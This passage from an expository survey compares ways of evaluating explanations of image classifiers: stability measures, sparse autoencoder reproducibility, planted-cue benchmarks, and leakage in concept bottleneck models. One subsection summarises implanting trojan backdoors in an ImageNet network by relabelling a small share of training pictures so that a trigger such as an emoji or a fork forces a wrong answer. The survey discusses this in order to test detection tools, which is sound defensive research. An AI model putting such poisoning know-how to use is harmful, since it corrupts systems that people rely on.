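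$$\text{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma \in \mathcal{S}} \left[ \frac{|\{\delta \in \mathcal{S}^{=} : \delta \le \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in \mathcal{S} : \delta \le \gamma\}|} + \frac{|\{\delta \in \mathcal{S}^{\neq} : \delta > \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in \mathcal{S} : \delta > \gamma\}|} - 1 \right].$$

Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 when both networks are right, and 0.35, 0.6 and 0.7 when only one is. The first group averages 0.2, so MeGe is $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. The best threshold for ReCo is 0.4. Four of the five distances up to 0.4 are from the first group, and both distances above it are from the second, so ReCo is $0.8 + 1 - 1 = 0.8$.

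Fel and colleagues computed MeGe and ReCo for seven saliency methods and a random control on four image datasets. To test the measures, they damaged the networks, either by adding noise to 5, 10 or 30% of the layers or by training with the same percentages of wrong labels. Both measures fell as the damage increased. They then ran the same test on a standard fidelity score, which correlates the importance a map gives to random sets of pixels, each 15% of the image, with the drop in the class score after setting those pixels to zero. On ImageNet, the fidelity score barely changed even for badly damaged networks. Fel and colleagues conclude that fidelity is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy explanation.

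That conclusion depends on what one wants to trust. A damaged network still computes something, and an explanation can describe that computation as faithfully as it could describe a healthy network's, so a fidelity score *should* stay flat in this experiment. Fel and colleagues similarly describe fidelity as a check that the explanation reflects the network's strategy, whether or not that strategy is good. MeGe and ReCo assess the network and the explanation method together, which is useful to an engineer choosing a system but less helpful for judging whether an explanation is accurate.

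Two retrained networks may also rely on different features. One might learn to recognise basketball by the jerseys and another by the ball. A faithful method would then produce different explanations and get a low MeGe, while a method that highlighted the player's face in both cases would get a high one. Explanations of two networks can therefore disagree and both be right, whereas at least one of two TCAV runs on the same network must be wrong if they disagree.

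The results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, let us compare the three measures directly.

| Saliency method | Fidelity | MeGe | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Saliency | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

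The three methods with the highest fidelity also have the highest ReCo, so ReCo mostly duplicates fidelity here. MeGe adds information, but it can be misleading. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × input have the lowest fidelity in the table, yet their MeGe is about as high as that of RISE. Fel and colleagues explain that both methods multiply the map by the input image. Because every network receives the same image, the maps agree partly because they all contain it.

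The MeGe values also need some caution. The distance can't exceed 1, so by the formula MeGe can't fall below 0.5, but two of the scores in the table do. Fel and colleagues must have scaled something differently, so the comparisons between methods are safer to rely on than the individual scores.

The paper suggests using MeGe and ReCo to choose between explanation methods that are already faithful. On ImageNet, GradCAM and RISE both had good fidelity, and RISE scored better on MeGe and ReCo. On CIFAR-10, GradCAM beat RISE on all three measures, so users have to choose again for each dataset and network.

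Fel and colleagues got their most striking result by training *1-Lipschitz* networks on CIFAR-10. In these networks, the output can't change by more than the input does, which rules out sudden jumps. ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad, from 0.15 to 0.81 for Saliency and from 0.52 to 0.84 for RISE. Only GradCAM++ got worse, falling from 0.49 to 0.24. The researchers read this as a sign that some networks are easier to explain than others. That may well be true, but the 1-Lipschitz networks were also much smaller than the ResNet-18 they replaced, with only three convolutional layers, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. Both types of network classified only about 78% of the images correctly.

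These experiments used saliency maps, but one could apply the same retraining test to concept explanations. This would be straightforward for TCAV, because the score for "striped" is a single number and we can compare it across five networks. Discovered concepts are harder to compare, because each retrained network has its own activation space and a direction in one has no obvious counterpart in another. Research on their stability has therefore mostly kept the network fixed and rerun the discovery.

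### New seeds for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can end with different dictionaries. In an example from *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), the second most important concept for the class "rabbit" in one run had no real counterpart in another. The closest direction had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

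To measure this for a whole dictionary, they pair the entries of the two runs one to one so that the average similarity is as high as possible:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)},$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the directions in the two dictionaries, all of length one, and $\pi$ runs over the possible pairings. The pairing is necessary because the order of the entries is arbitrary, and entry 12 in one run may be entry 1,507 in the next.

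The comparison used four runs on DINOv2, a large image network, that differed only in their random seed. The dictionaries had 2,000 entries. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that a dictionary reproduces.

| Method | Stability | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 0.710 | 83.9% |
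| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |

TopK and JumpReLU, two common ways of keeping most entries at zero, both reconstruct the activations well but learn quite different dictionaries when retrained with a new seed. Changing 5 or 10% of the data had a similar effect. The older factorisation methods, related to the one in CRAFT, are much more stable but lose a third or more of the variation. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a program that ignored the data and always returned the same dictionary would score 1.

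The last row is the remedy that Fel and colleagues propose. An ordinary autoencoder can place its directions anywhere in activation space. The archetypal version builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations, plus a small correction:

$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

The rows of $C$ are 32,000 typical activations from a clustering program. Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to one, and $\Lambda$ is the correction, whose size is strictly limited. The directions have to stay close to the data, so they can vary less between runs.

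The improvement from 0.54 to 0.93 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality is impressive, but some of it may come from how the runs begin. In the published pseudocode, the initial dictionary consists of the first rows of $C$. If two runs share a clustering, they start from identical directions, whereas ordinary autoencoders start from random ones. Repeating the clustering with a new seed for every run would make the comparison fairer.

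Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts reappear in a rerun and the rest are new. The average alone doesn't establish this, because it would also be about 0.5 if every concept reappeared with its direction rotated by 60 degrees.

### What happens to the entries that don't come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tracked individual entries, though in a language model rather than an image classifier. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For an entry in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, entries reappeared in about 75% of runs. Many reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively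 few were in between, so for GPT-2 the average seems to combine entries that recur across runs with entries that are new to a run.

Stable entries (those that came back in at least 95% of runs) were active on 0.44% of the text fragments, compared with 0.18% for unstable entries (those that came back in at most 5%). Automatic descriptions of unstable entries often mentioned superficial patterns, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable entries. Switching off unstable entries also did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than switching off stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable entries to make up for their lower activity.

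Gerasimov and colleagues found that although the individual directions of the unstable entries changed from run to run, together they filled much the same region of activation space each time, so the entries were not just noise.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose one run describes a three-dimensional region with the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Another run uses

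$$\tfrac13(2,\,2,\,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,\,2,\,2), \qquad \tfrac13(2,\,-1,\,2).$$

These three directions also have length one and are at right angles to each other, and they can describe exactly the same points as the first three. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction from the first run and one from the second is $2/3$, just below the threshold of 0.7, so none of the three concepts has reappeared by the count that Gerasimov and colleagues use.

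If this is what happens, the autoencoder has found something real about the network but divided it up arbitrarily. The analyst can report that the network uses this region of activation space, but shouldn't name each direction in it. But names are easy to produce. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which automatic tools wrote plausible descriptions for autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing.

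To keep only what is reproducible, they also pooled the dictionary entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new autoencoder from the entries most likely to reappear. After brief training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But when they trained such an autoencoder further, some of its entries drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

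The same proportions may not hold for image classifiers. The 0.54 for DINOv2 is an average similarity and the 75% for GPT-2 is a share of reappearances, so we can't compare the two. The counting method is easy to apply to image classifiers, though. An analyst who wants to report that a network relies on entry 412, "striped belly", can train a few more autoencoders and check whether a similar entry appears again.

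## The view that methods should be tested where the answer is known

To find out whether a stable explanation is also correct, researchers must already know which cues the network uses. Supporters of this fourth view therefore train a network on pictures with a planted cue, such as a caption or a hospital tag, check that the network has learned to use the cue, and then see which explanation methods identify it.

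### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV this way in the paper that introduced it. They took pictures from three arbitrary classes (zebra, cab and cucumber) and wrote a caption into each. Without noise, the caption always matched the class, so every cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit" instead. They trained four networks, each on pictures with a different level of caption noise. Each network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both.

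Kim and colleagues tested the networks on pictures without captions to see what the networks had learned. Accuracy would be low if a network had relied on captions and high if it recognised the objects. They call this accuracy an approximate ground truth. A network that can use either cue also does well without captions, so high accuracy shows that the object was enough but not that the network ignored the caption.

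They then computed one CAV from each class's pictures and another from captions with the surrounding pixels shuffled. For cabs, the networks used the object more than the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the object was high. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes used the object and sometimes the caption. Accuracy on cucumber images without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the object.

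Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people on Mechanical Turk to get the same information from saliency maps. They used the networks with 0% and 100% noise and two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each of six tasks, a worker saw four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the object and of the caption on ten-point scales, and said how confident they were. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other didn't.

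TCAV clearly did better, but the comparison is uneven because the workers never saw TCAV scores. The experiment compares those scores with people's readings of saliency maps. The 52% result shows that workers could not reliably tell from the maps which cue mattered, but the maps could have been accurate and still hard to read.

### Dogs in bamboo forests

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger test called BAM. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, so knowing the object doesn't help predict the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

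Yang and Kim checked that the networks had learned what they were supposed to. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, which is about chance, and the scene network's didn't fall at all. Greying out the scenes had the opposite effect. We still don't know exactly how important a dog is to either network, but we do know that it matters more to the object network. The *model contrast score* measures whether an explanation method reflects this:

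$$\text{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}}),$$

where $G$ is the average importance that the method gives to the object's pixels in that network, or the TCAV score for the object. A method that highlights every dog regardless of the network scores about zero. TCAV had the highest score, closely followed by GradCAM.

They also trained ten scene networks in which dogs appeared in every picture of one scene class, two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog helps identify a bamboo forest if dogs appear only there, but not if they appear in every class. TCAV again best matched the accuracy that each network lost on bamboo forests without the dog, followed by GradCAM. That loss was between 14 and 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in one to six classes, and at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more, so the test mostly shows whether a method can tell if the dog matters,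 rather than how much.

BAM's two other measures test for false positives in a single network. The first is how often a method gives a pasted object less importance than the scene pixels it covers, as it should for the scene network. The second uses a pasted dog whose pixels have been adjusted so that adding it hardly changes any of the logits. In over 80% of the pictures, most saliency methods still gave the dog much more importance than the pixels it replaced. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best on both measures.

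Neither test applies to TCAV, because TCAV gives one score per class rather than one per picture. Its good result therefore comes from the contrast score alone. That score used a CAV made from 100 pictures with pasted dogs and 100 without any pasted object, which are cleaner concept examples than most analysts have.

### Birds that software can redraw

Both tests have to remove something from a picture to check what the network uses, which may leave the picture looking unnatural. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoid this in *FunnyBirds* by drawing their own pictures. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and picked 50 at random as species. The software renders each bird with random background objects, lighting and viewpoint, and can also render the same bird without a beak.

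A bird without a beak would normally be outside the network's training data, like the grey patches in a deletion test. Hesse and colleagues therefore include incomplete birds in the training set and label each one with every species it could belong to. They then measure the beak's importance as the drop in the species' logit when the beak is removed.

They convert each explanation into an importance score for each part, for example by adding up a heatmap's values inside the beak, and grade it on three qualities. *Completeness* asks whether the explanation finds the parts that matter without including others. Keeping only the parts it names should preserve the prediction, for instance, and removing them should change it. *Contrastivity* asks whether explanations for two different species point to different parts. *Correctness* compares the order of the parts with the order of the logit drops:

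$$\text{correctness} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n ,$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for test picture $n$. Suppose the logit falls most without the beak, then without the wings, tail, feet and eyes in that order. An explanation that swaps the beak and the wings has a correlation of 0.9 and scores 0.95. Random orders score 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.6 is poor.

The table shows the average of the three qualities for methods that work on any network. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer design than the other two. LIME is the method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's wolf and husky paper.

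| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| GradCAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

LIME found the important parts about as completely as Integrated Gradients, but it gives no meaningful degrees of importance, which correctness and contrastivity require. BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, had the highest score of the 24 combinations of network and method, at 0.90. Every method was weak on correctness. They tended to find the parts that mattered but could not reliably rank them by importance.

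ProtoPNet, the network that compares patches with prototypes, did badly. Of 1,000 patches it matched to a prototype, only 510 showed a bird part that was also in the prototype, and 26.3% touched no bird part at all. This fits the trouble people had with prototypes in the HIVE studies.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" assumes each part contributes on its own. As in ROAR, if the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify a species, both therefore look unimportant. One of the completeness checks also gives full marks to an explanation that names any sufficient combination of parts, even if the network used a different one. The benchmark hasn't settled much about concept explanations, since none of the 24 combinations of models and explanation methods includes TCAV or a discovery method such as ACE.

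### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researcher knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for diagnosing arthritis from X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a tag the hospital prints on the pictures. They ask whether an explanation would help her discover this.

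They planted three cues (a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each cue appeared with one class only. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They called a network *spurious* if more than 85% moved and *normal* if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

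Saliency maps of spurious networks did highlight the tag when it was in the picture. Unfortunately, so did maps of normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the network that ignored it. An engineer who saw the tag light up would have learned nothing from it. (The ideal map may also be too strict. Moving 85% of the pictures shows that the tag can decide the answer, but not that the network ignores everything else when the tag is there.)

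TCAV did better on the tag and the stripes. With a CAV for either one, it distinguished the spurious networks from the normal ones, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency methods. It missed the blur even with a CAV for it. TCAV does not help an engineer who has only the medical concepts to test, because the scores for those concepts did not differ significantly between a spurious and a normal network. The test covered only a handful of concepts, so it may have missed a small difference.

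Adebayo and colleagues then ran a trial with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. "Influence" is a method that shows which training pictures mattered most for a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

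| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning clearly rejected the spurious network. Among participants who weren't warned, people with explanations doubted it slightly more than people without them.

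This isn't surprising for TCAV, since the analyst has to choose the concepts. The study doesn't cover methods such as ACE that search for concepts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing explanation methods of all types on that task.

### Forks and cicadas

If the available pictures don't contain the cue, an analyst can use a program to generate pictures that do. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this on *trojans*, which are faults deliberately trained into a network so that it gives a particular wrong answer when a picture contains a particular trigger. They implanted 12 trojans in one ImageNet network by altering or relabelling a small share of the training pictures, about 1 in 3,000 for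 most triggers.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers of this type worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji makes it a bullfrog | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole picture | Elephant skin makes it ice cream | 82–100% |
| An object that is naturally present | A fork makes it a cicada | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods on an easy version of the task, using pictures that already contained a patch. Most struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

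They then tried nine tools that synthesise pictures from the network alone. One hundred people looked at the output of each tool and chose the trigger from eight options, and another hundred saw the output of all nine tools together. Several tools beat the 12.5% expected from guessing, but none got people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing all the outputs together gave the best result, though not by a significant margin.

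Feature visualisation, which Borowski and colleagues had tested on single units, gave mixed results. Pictures that excited the output for the wrong class helped more than pictures that excited the ten internal units most closely associated with it. Casper and colleagues think this is probably because a network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units. That would also be a reason to look for concepts as directions in activation space.

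The synthesis tools don't require the user to suspect a particular cue beforehand, so of the methods here they come closest to meeting the needs of the engineer with the X-rays. But the trial was easier than her task, because one of its eight options was always correct.

### The rule behind the labels

Newer tests differ in what they count as the known answer. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. They want explanations to match the features that influence the prediction, even if the model learned the wrong ones. Their benchmark extends the part removal of FunnyBirds to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and they report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested.

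Some recent datasets for concept explanations come with the exact rules that determine each picture's label. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) generates pictures from 16 abstract patterns and assigns them to three classes using six rules, each of which mentions eight patterns. *E-TCAV* (2026), which aims to make TCAV more efficient, uses pictures of large shapes with smaller shapes inside, where the combination of small shapes determines the class. But a network could learn a shorter rule if one happened to work on the training pictures, and an accurate explanation of the network would then differ from the official rule.

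Writing the classifier by hand would remove any doubt about what it uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark for tabular data that does this with explicit rules. But such a model has no learned activations, so it cannot be used to test TCAV or any other method that needs more than inputs and outputs.

### Checking explanations against human annotations

Using real photographs in which people have already marked the concepts would take much less work. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did this with CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species annotated with 112 concepts such as "white throat". They studied a *post-hoc concept bottleneck model*, which takes a trained network, measures how far a picture's activation extends along the CAV for each concept, and predicts the species from a weighted sum of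 these amounts. A concept's importance for a picture is its amount times its weight.

They found that the most important concept was actually present in 55.4% of correctly classified pictures. For one American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". They also drew a heatmap for each concept and checked whether the brightest region contained the centre of the right body part. The heatmaps did only slightly better than chance. The region contained the centre 13.3% of the time when it covered a twelfth of the picture and 59.0% of the time when it covered half, compared with about 8% and 50% for a region placed at random.

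The heatmap result suggests that heatmaps are a poor guide to where the model saw a concept. The 55.4% is harder to interpret, because a concept's amount and weight can both be negative, which makes their product positive. The model may have correctly counted the *absence* of a white throat as evidence for a redstart, and the test would still have marked this as an error. When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by amount alone, the top one was present 85.4% of the time, which suggests that the weights account for much of the problem.

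A third score, on a scale from −1 to 1, compares the weights for each concept across all species with the annotations. It was −0.63 for "black eye", but a strongly negative score may not mean much for a concept that most species share. Raising the weight of "black eye" by the same amount for every species would shift all the logits equally and change no predictions.

Annotations are a weaker standard than planted cues because they record what is in a picture, not what the network used. An explanation that credited the basketball when the network had relied on the jerseys would still pass a test of presence and location. Conversely, the "white throat" number did go into the redstart prediction, but the annotation casts doubt on whether "white throat" is a good name for it. Aysel and colleagues describe their scores as sanity checks that don't directly measure whether the concepts are useful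 as an explanation. That seems right, though failing a sanity check is still informative.

### From planted cues to ordinary networks

One objection to planted cues is that they are too simple. A smiley emoji has sharp edges and always looks much the same. An ordinary network may combine dozens of faint, unnamed cues, and a method that finds the emoji might miss all of them.

Yang and Kim accept that a method that passes BAM may still fail on natural pictures, but they argue that BAM is an easier test, so a method that fails it is likely to fail harder ones. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about trojans, which networks tend to learn especially strongly, so real faults may be much harder to find. If this is right, the failures in these experiments are stronger evidence than the successes. But the argument assumes that the planted case is easier in every way that matters, which is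 not always true. Hesse and colleagues suggest that GradCAM and RISE may have scored lower because the parts of their birds are fairly small, which would be less of a problem with a fire engine.

Hesse and colleagues also tried more realistic birds, with textured parts and photographs as backgrounds, and their results hardly changed. This helps a little, although the birds still differed in only five parts. Hesse and colleagues recommend using benchmarks of natural pictures as well.

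Another objection is that the network may not use the planted cue as intended. In the cab pictures with no noise in the captions, the caption predicted the class perfectly, yet the network relied more on the cab. The fork trigger worked less than a third of the time, so a tool that failed to find forks was missing a cue that often had no effect on the network. Researchers can address this by measuring what the network does before grading any explanation, as the caption-free test and BAM's removal of the dogs do. Planted tests then depend on interventions, but a researcher who made the pictures can remove a cue cleanly and train the network on pictures without it, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs.

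Integrated Gradients, which works from gradients, did better on FunnyBirds than the perturbation methods RISE and LIME. Those two might seem to have an unfair advantage, because they estimate importance by hiding parts of the picture and measuring how the output changes, which is roughly how FunnyBirds defines the right answer.

Developers can also tune their methods to a benchmark, sometimes without trying to cheat. In FunnyBirds, the cutoff above which a part counts as important is chosen to give the best balance of completeness scores. Casper and colleagues developed two of their nine tools as variants of the one that had done best on the same 12 trojans. The remedy is to keep changing the test, which is easier with planted cues than with photographs that people have to annotate. FunnyBirds has more than 2,500 unused combinations of parts, and anyone can implant a new trojan and keep the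 trigger secret until the explanations have been submitted.

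## The view that concepts should be built into the classifier

Human trials, deletion curves and planted cues are all ways to check an explanation made for a finished classifier. Since such an explanation can always be wrong, Rudin wants classifiers whose explanation is part of the computation. If a classifier computes its zebra logit from a formula that includes a score for "striped", nobody has to estimate afterwards how much that score mattered.

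### How a bottleneck works

The best-known design is the *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe it as two parts in a row. A concept network $g$ turns the image $x$ into a list of scores, one per concept, and a second part called the head, $f$, computes the class from those scores alone:

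$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

The training pictures need labels for their concepts as well as their class. Koh and colleagues gave three ways to use them. In *independent* training, the two parts learn separately, and the head learns from the true concept labels. In *sequential* training, the concept network learns first and the head then learns from its predicted scores. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

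$$\lambda\, L_c\big(g(x), c\big) + L_y\big(f(g(x)), y\big),$$

where $L_c$ penalises wrong concepts, $L_y$ penalises wrong classes, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda = 0$ the result is an ordinary classifier, and nothing ties the scores in the middle to their names.

Suppose a toy model has two concepts and two classes, with these logits:

$$\text{zebra} = 4 \times \text{striped} + \text{mane}, \qquad \text{horse} = 2 \times \text{mane} - 2 \times \text{striped}.$$

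A model gives a zebra standing in deep shade 0.1 for "striped" and 0.9 for "mane". The zebra logit is 1.3 and the horse logit is 1.6, so the model predicts "horse" because the stripe score is low. If a person who can see the stripes sets that score to 1, the zebra logit rises to 4.9, the horse logit falls to −0.2, and the prediction changes to "zebra". Such corrections, called *interventions*, are one of the main attractions of the design.

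The design guarantees that the concept scores determine the class, but the score named "striped" may not measure stripes, because that depends on what the concept network learned.

An extreme case shows that one of these claims can be true while the other is false. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a bottleneck with enough concepts can classify accurately even if its concept weights are random. Each "concept" is then an arbitrary mixture of the network's features, and with enough of them a linear head can recover the features and classify as before. The class still follows exactly from the scores for "striped" and "mane", but those names don't describe what the scores measure.

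### Leakage

A trained bottleneck can fail less obviously. Suppose we add donkeys to the toy model. Horses and donkeys both have manes and no stripes, so the true concepts don't distinguish them. Joint training rewards the network for separating them anyway, and it can do so using the unused range of the "striped" score. Let the horse logit be 0, the donkey logit $20s - 3$ and the zebra logit $40s - 15$, where $s$ is the score for "striped".

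| Picture | Score for "striped" | Horse logit | Donkey logit | Zebra logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.05 | 0 | −2 | −13 | Horse |
| Donkey | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | −5 | Donkey |
| Zebra | 0.95 | 0 | 16 | 23 | Zebra |
| Donkey, score corrected to 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −15 | Horse |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the concept predictions are all correct, and so are the predicted classes in the first three rows. But the stripe score also encodes whether an unstriped animal is a donkey, perhaps based on the length of its ears. If a person who knows that donkeys have no stripes corrects the score from 0.25 to 0, the classifier will no longer predict the right class.

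*Leakage* occurs when concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts themselves provide. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a score for "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team. Parisini and colleagues describe a more serious case, a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't record. The model may encode that information in the score for a concept such as tumour grade, and a doctor who then corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

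Parisini and colleagues also produced leakage in a small experiment with two yes-or-no concepts, where the class was "yes" if either concept was present. With weak concept supervision ($\lambda = 0.01$), the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the class than like the concept itself.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

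$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

Here $H(y \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the class for someone who knows the true concepts, and the other term is the uncertainty that remains once they also see the predicted scores. In the donkey example, with equal numbers of the three animals, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty for two thirds of the pictures and none for the zebras. The predicted scores remove all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is about 0.67 bits.

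For a real model, estimating the two uncertainties requires two extra classifiers, one trained with the predicted scores and one without. Makonnen and colleagues tested this mostly on artificial data where they controlled the leakage. The estimates generally moved in the right direction, but their reliability depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information.

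Parisini and colleagues score two types of leakage. *Concepts-task leakage* is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the class, beyond what its true value carries. *Interconcept leakage* is the extra information that predicted concepts carry about each other. They report that these scores predict how well a model responds to interventions, which they consider the only robust sign that a bottleneck is interpretable. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that extra information about the class can be useful, if well controlled, when the concept list is incomplete, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable.

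A benchmark from June 2026, *Measuring What Matters*, computed both scores for four designs.

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of one number, which leaves more room for other information. ECBM looks almost perfect only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concept scores, so leakage into those scores isn't needed to predict the class. Each design was trained only once, so small differences between the figures may not mean much.

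The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the head uses it. In the toy model, this removes the difference between 0.05 and 0.25, so the model can no longer tell donkeys from horses. Parisini and colleagues say that a model with rounded scores and independent training has no leakage by definition. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found some leakage, though weaker, even with yes-or-no concepts. Rounded scores can still leak through their mistakes, for instance if the concept network calls donkeys striped more often than horses. A head trained only on true concept labels can't have learned to use such mistakes. Preventing leakage lowers accuracy whenever the listed concepts don't determine the class, as with the donkeys.

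### Concepts that occur together

Preventing leakage doesn't ensure that a concept score measures the concept it is named for. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) trained only the concept network, with no class labels that could leak. They used the CUB bird photographs, which are labelled with the concepts they contain but not where those concepts appear. When they edited the bill out of a photograph, the network still gave high scores to "black bill", "bill shorter than head" and "all-purpose bill". Two of the three scores stayed high even after they removed the whole head.

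Training doesn't penalise this as long as the substitute cue usually appears with the concept. A dataset of German traffic signs, in which the digits 1 and 2 often appear together, gave a similar result. Erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed the score for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both.

To control the correlation, Heidemann and colleagues generated pictures of six three-dimensional shapes. They trained networks on sets in which two of the shapes, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat facets), appeared together more and more often, and tested each network on pictures where the shapes appeared independently. Accuracy on the torus stayed high, but accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data. When the two always appeared together in training, the network got 99.5% on the torus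 and 43.1% on the icosphere, apparently because it had learned to find the torus and report both shapes.

Correlating two concepts also reduced accuracy on others. When cubes always appeared with a torus, accuracy fell to 44.0% on cubes and to 77.2% on cylinders, although cylinders weren't correlated with either shape. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders by 21.1 percentage points, which suggests that cubes and cylinders had shared visual features in the original network.

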